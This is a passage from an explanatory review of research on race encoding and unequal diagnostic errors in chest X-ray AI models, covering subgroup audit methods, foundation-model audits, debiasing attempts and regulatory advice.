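Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, came to a rather different conclusion. They used 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and a set of foundation models, whose features they kept frozen. For each patient characteristic, they worked out how the features differ on average between, say, Black and White patients and subtracted that difference. They then retrained the final diagnostic layer and measured how much worse it did:

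dependence = AUC(original features) − AUC(features with the characteristic subtracted)

Across six models and ten findings, the models' features predicted race with an average AUC of 0.83, but subtracting race from them lowered the diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. The features predicted sex even better, at 0.94, and subtracting it lowered the diagnostic AUC even less. They predicted heart failure less well, at 0.77, but subtracting it lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.018. The size of the drop depended mostly on how closely the characteristic was associated with the finding in the patients' records, and hardly at all on how strongly the model encoded it.

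The models' AUC nevertheless differed by an average of 0.069 between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups. Subtracting race narrowed this gap only from 0.071 to 0.070 in the six models where the team tried it, and subtracting heart failure and an associated heart-rhythm disorder widened it to 0.079. The team also found both low dependence on race and a persistent gap in CheXzero, a model that *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* had examined for bias.

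The subtraction removes only the linear part of the racial information. A small neural network could still predict race from what was left, with an AUC of 0.91. A stronger, nonlinear removal left race and sex as the least important of the five characteristics tested, but did not eliminate their effect.

### Why both results can hold

Yang and colleagues trained whole networks to diagnose disease, while Kim and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of existing features. The more important difference is how the two groups measured fairness.

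Suppose a network uses race by lowering every Black patient's effusion score by the same amount. It still ranks Black patients in the same order, so the AUC within the group stays the same. But if the same cut-off applies to everyone, more Black patients with an effusion fall below it. Yang's measure would detect this, unlike Kim's gap in AUC.

The same reasoning limits what Kim's team could have learned by subtracting race. Removing an average difference shifts every score in a group equally, so it can change the AUC within that group only indirectly, when the final layer is retrained. The race gap would have stayed at about 0.07 even if the models had been using race to shift a whole group's scores.

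The drop of 0.0015 is better evidence, because the overall AUC also compares patients from different groups. But a small change in AUC can accompany a noticeable change in errors. In Glocker's MIMIC-CXR data, about a fifth of the X-rays come from Black patients, and effusion appears in 16 per cent of Black patients' X-rays and 27 per cent of White patients'. In a hypothetical population of Black and White patients with these proportions, suppose the scores follow bell curves, with ill patients averaging 1.5 standard deviations above healthy ones, and the cut-off gives 20 per cent of healthy patients a false alarm. Lowering every Black patient's score by 0.2 standard deviations would then raise the overall AUC by only about 0.002, but it would reduce the share of effusions detected in Black patients from 74 to 68 per cent.

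Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found gaps of this kind in practice. They built 117 chest X-ray models from nine public networks and compared racial groups within each hospital. In MIMIC-CXR, none of the differences in AUC was statistically significant. The median difference was 0.060, and chance would produce about 0.046 because some groups are small. Much of the 0.069 difference in Kim's study may therefore be noise. But at the shared cut-off, false-alarm rates differed significantly in 107 of the 117 models. Among X-rays without the finding, the group with the most false alarms typically had 12 more per 100 than the group with the fewest.

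Lotfinia and colleagues found a gap of about the same size when they trained only a network's final layer on disease labels and left its other weights random, so a model can produce such a gap without having learned features that recognise race. The network could still have used race, because Glocker's results show that even random features contain enough information to predict it moderately well.

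This evidence does not establish whether race recognition causes the unequal errors. Yang's correlation could arise because some training settings both strengthen the encoding of race and widen the gaps, without one causing the other. Kim's subtraction leaves behind nonlinear traces of race that a more flexible model could use. It also removes part of anything correlated with race, so even a large drop in AUC would not have proved that the models were using race itself. Developers commonly train a foundation model further on the diagnostic task before a hospital uses it, which can change its features considerably. Kim and colleagues did not test whether their result holds after this training.

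## How did the finding change the way medical AI is tested for bias?

Researchers were already comparing medical AI's errors across patient groups before the race study. Seyyed-Kalantari's group had done so for chest X-rays in 2021. Two of Gichoya's co-authors had also helped write a paper on auditing medical algorithms, which The Lancet Digital Health published one issue before the race study. The race study gave auditors something else to measure, namely how much a diagnostic model can infer about the patient.

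Work that reuses the study's data or methods is better evidence of its influence than a citation, which may be only a line in an introduction. For example, in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) audited a foundation model using the same CheXpert X-rays as Gichoya's team, split into the same training and test sets.

### How a subgroup audit works

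Auditors first choose which groups to compare. Glocker's team compared women with men, and Asian, Black and White patients with each other. Testing narrower groups, such as Black women, can reveal gaps that don't show up in broader ones, but narrower groups contain fewer patients, so estimates of their error rates are less certain.

Next, the auditors fix a cut-off, the score above which the model counts as reporting the disease. Glocker's team set it separately for each model, so that 20 per cent of all patients without the disease got a false alarm. They then applied that cut-off to every group and worked out two rates for each: the share of ill patients the model detected and the share of healthy patients it flagged by mistake. The difference between the two is called Youden's J:

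J = detection rate − false-alarm rate

A perfect model has a J of 1 and a useless one has a J of 0. J is convenient but, like AUC, can hide a harmful shift in one group's scores. If detection falls from 74 to 68 per cent and false alarms fall from 20 to 15 per cent, J drops only from 0.54 to 0.53, so auditors also need to look at both rates.

To see how much of a gap could be due to chance, the team redrew the test set at random 2,000 times, allowing the same X-ray to appear more than once, and recalculated the results each time. The confidence interval covers the middle 95 per cent of those results. The last step is to check whether the groups differ in age or rate of illness. Glocker's team evened out these differences by resampling the test patients, as in its earlier study.

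### Two audits of foundation models

Glocker's team examined a model that Sellergren and colleagues had pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The model is appealing because a hospital can use it to build a disease detector with very few images of its own. Sellergren's group had built a tuberculosis detector with an AUC of 0.95 from 45 X-rays. Users send in images and get back the model's features, but they cannot change the model.

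Glocker and colleagues used 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients to compare three small classifiers, trained on the foundation model's features, with a DenseNet-121 they had earlier trained directly on CheXpert. With the foundation model, J for pleural effusion was 10.7 to 11.6 per cent lower for Black patients than the average across groups, and J for "no finding" was 6.8 to 7.8 per cent lower for women. These are relative drops, so an 11 per cent drop would lower a J of 0.60 to about 0.53. The gaps were considerably larger than the DenseNet's, and the foundation model's classifiers also did worse overall.

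The team also looked at the three directions in which the features varied most, which mainly separated ill patients from healthy ones. Sex and racial groups differed significantly along these directions in 10 of 12 comparisons, versus 4 of 12 for the DenseNet.

Glocker's team concluded that the foundation model might be unsafe for clinical use. Their audit is good evidence of unequal performance but can't isolate the cause. Training on CheXpert updated all of the DenseNet's layers but left the foundation model's frozen, and the team acknowledged that this might explain part of the difference. Sellergren's group had used CheXpert to test how well the foundation model worked on new data, so a developer can evaluate a model on a dataset and still miss unequal performance.

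The second audit, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, examines CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. To make a diagnosis, CheXzero compares an image with two sentences, one stating that the patient has the disease and one stating that the patient does not. It learned without disease labels, so in theory it might inherit less bias from human labelling.

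This audit included the experiment with radiologists that the 2022 article lacked. Three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience in chest imaging, judged the sex, age group and race of patients from 480 MIMIC-CXR images, with equal numbers from each group. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and only marginally better than chance on race. A test of CheXzero's frozen features gave an AUC of 0.78 for identifying Black patients, 0.92 for women and 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40.

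The comparison favours the model, because the researchers trained its new final layer on race labels and gave the radiologists no practice. The radiologists also had to choose one category, while the model gave a score, and scoring usually produces a higher AUC than choosing a category. The result supports the claim that radiologists do not ordinarily see race in an X-ray, but they could still possibly learn to.

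The researchers then compared diagnoses on 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with an AUC of 0.94 for effusion, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more between groups than theirs did. The evidence on race is weak because Black patients account for about 5 per cent of CheXpert, which would mean some 36 of these images, and fewer with any one disease. The p-values, which go as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, are hard to believe for so few images. Presumably the team treated 1,000 random redraws of the same test set as independent observations.

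In tests on 357,167 MIMIC-CXR images, CheXzero more often called ill patients healthy if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40, and the rate was higher still for Black women. However, the researchers did not match the groups, which differed significantly in disease frequency. They also compared CheXzero with a conventional network of similar accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR but generally larger ones on the four other datasets, so foundation models are not always less fair.

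### Making race harder to detect

If race recognition causes unequal errors, weakening it should reduce them. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tried to weaken it with image augmentation, which means training a network on altered copies of its images. They rotated X-rays by up to 90 degrees, skewed them, shrank them to as little as 40 per cent of their size and applied a fisheye effect, hoping to stop the network from relying on specific patterns linked to race. Five of the six authors, including Gichoya, had worked on the race-recognition study.

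Networks trained to predict race became worse at it, with AUC falling from 0.95 to 0.83 for Black patients, from 0.95 to 0.82 for White patients and from 0.94 to 0.71 for Asian patients. Diagnostic networks trained on altered images also encoded less demographic information, but their average diagnostic AUC fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

The effect on fairness between racial groups was tiny. Averaged over ten findings, the gap in error rate fell from 0.055 (confidence interval 0.010 to 0.100) to 0.052 (0.007 to 0.097), which the abstract describes as a reduction of 5.45 per cent. The racial gap in calibration rose slightly, from 0.015 to 0.018. Race recognition may not have been causing most of the gap in error rate, or the networks may have retained enough racial information to keep using it. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their method had not eliminated race recognition, and found it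 alarming that their networks were still better at predicting race than at detecting disease.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* also suggests that a narrower gap in diagnostic performance between racial groups need not come from weaker racial encoding. Sutariya and Petersen found that cropping images to the lungs weakened racial encoding on CheXpert, their outside dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the source of their training images, none of their methods made much difference, and the AUC for race stayed between 0.63 and 0.64. Evening out the contrast in small tiles of each image left the AUC for race on CheXpert unchanged at 0.62, but the average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups narrowed from 0.078 to 0.071, most of the improvement seen with cropping. They gave no confidence intervals for these gaps, so the changes may be noise.

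### Changing the race in an image

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, tested more directly whether a model uses race. They asked whether its diagnosis would change if the patient's race were different and everything else stayed the same. A model passes if, for any two races a and a′,

E[ŷ | do(A = a), Z = z] = E[ŷ | do(A = a′), Z = z]

Here ŷ is the model's diagnosis, A is race, z is everything else that shapes the image, and "do" means setting race to a chosen value. Real X-rays can't show the same person as a member of two races, so the team generated them. They trained an image generator to turn each X-ray into a compact code and a second network to remove racial information from that code. The generator then rebuilt each X-ray in three versions, as that of an Asian, a Black and a White patient. The test flagged a diagnostic model if its answers differed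 between versions by more than chance would explain.

They tried the test on 100 disease classifiers for each of two datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. It flagged about 96 per cent of the models that depended strongly on race and about 15 per cent of those that depended on it least. Some flags in the second group may be correct, because it includes models that depend slightly on race. All the effusion classifiers fell in the more dependent range in both datasets. Effusion was also the finding for which Glocker's earlier study could not remove the racial gap by matching patients.

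These detection rates are not fully independent of the test, because Ma and colleagues had no true measure of how much each real model depended on race and estimated it with codes from the same generator. On artificial data, where they knew the true dependence, the test flagged 96 per cent of biased models and 22 per cent of nearly unbiased ones.

To check the generator, Ma's team used a race classifier like the one Gichoya's team had introduced. It could tell real X-rays of White and Black patients apart with an AUC of 0.98, but scored only 0.56 when converted images replaced the real ones for one group. The drop suggests that the conversion changed what such classifiers detect, but it doesn't rule out other changes. If Black patients in the data more often have enlarged hearts, for example, the generator might alter heart size along with race, and the test would then penalise a model for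 detecting disease. Ma's team recognised this risk and advised asking radiologists to inspect the generated images.

### Should developers remove racial information?

Wang's team thought that stopping a model from learning demographic information was one way to keep it from copying human bias. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematical argument against this approach in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, which does not draw on Gichoya's study.

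They divided the features of an image into those that the disease causes, X_Z, and those that membership of a group causes, X_A. Group information is irrelevant to the label Y if

P(Y | X_Z) = P(Y | X_Z, X_A)

They argued that if this holds in the training data, an ordinary network will not encode the group, so there is nothing to remove. Otherwise, the network will encode the group because that helps it predict the label. Removing the information will then make its predictions worse, as long as the patients it is later used on resemble those in the training data.

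The first half of the argument holds only if networks discard information they don't need. Glocker's earlier tests suggest that real networks don't, since even an untrained one had features that predicted race. A developer might therefore be able to remove unneeded racial information without making diagnosis worse, though this wouldn't improve it either.

Jones and colleagues also did 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and eye images. When training and test data came from the same source, removing group information left accuracy about the same or lowered it. They then deliberately biased the training data against one group and tested on unbiased data. Removal helped that group when they had corrupted its images and the group was easy to recognise, as racial groups are in chest X-rays. It helped little when they had left out some of its patients or corrupted its labels. So removal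 makes most sense when developers have reason to think their data contain a misleading link that will be absent where doctors use the model, though they will rarely know this in advance.

Another objection is that a fair model may need group information. If a disease looks slightly different in women and men, a model that can't distinguish the two has to apply one rule to both, and training will favour the rule that suits the larger group. Being unable to identify groups also doesn't guarantee equal errors, because a model may do worse for patients with poorer images whether or not it can identify their group.

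This case is easier to make for sex than for race. Race is a social category, so anything medically useful would be a physical trait that correlates with it, and a model could learn that trait directly. There is a little evidence that group information can help. In the CheXzero audit, researchers added the patient's group to the sentences that the model compares with the image, for instance writing "the female patient" instead of "the patient". This reduced the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding", but not for pneumonia.

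### Gichoya's later advice and the response in policy

The study entered policy discussion before its journal publication, when co-author Matthew Lungren drew on the preprint in a 2021 policy brief for Stanford HAI, *Risks of AI Race Detection in the Medical System*. Lungren proposed that the regulation and approval of imaging AI should include audits on data that record race, sex and age. He doubted that distorting images would do much to remove bias, and Wang's later finding of a small effect on racial gaps gives that view some support. The brief is not evidence that any regulator adopted his proposal.

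Gichoya's own advice became broader. The 2022 article had mainly asked developers to audit finished models. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) advised them to look for bias at every stage, starting with the choice of what to predict. Its example was a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race, but it estimated need from past healthcare costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the algorithm referred fewer Black patients.

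They warned against leaving small groups out of datasets or merging them into "other", and pointed out that only two of 23 chest X-ray datasets (8.7 per cent) reported race or ethnicity. They also doubted that adding more patients from a minority group is enough, because those who get scanned may differ from those who don't. Synthetic images don't easily solve the problem either, since their preliminary work had found racial signals in those too.

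They still thought race would be hard to remove, because patterns of healthcare use can act as a proxy for it. Their possible remedies for shortcuts included masking everything outside the lungs and evening out contrast. Sutariya and Petersen later tested versions of both, with modest results. They urged developers not to rely on mathematical definitions of fairness alone, and to decide with clinicians, patients and communities what bias would mean for a particular model. They also wanted hospitals to keep monitoring performance after deployment, because new equipment or software can make a model fail without anyone noticing.

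Gichoya and colleagues criticised regulators. They cited a review of 151 imaging AI products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by November 2021, of which only 4 per cent reported patient demographics. They wrote that American, Canadian, European and British authorities told developers to consider bias without explaining how to evaluate it or what would happen if they ignored it. They also saw no incentive for manufacturers to address bias in a first application, since any later change to the model requires a new submission.
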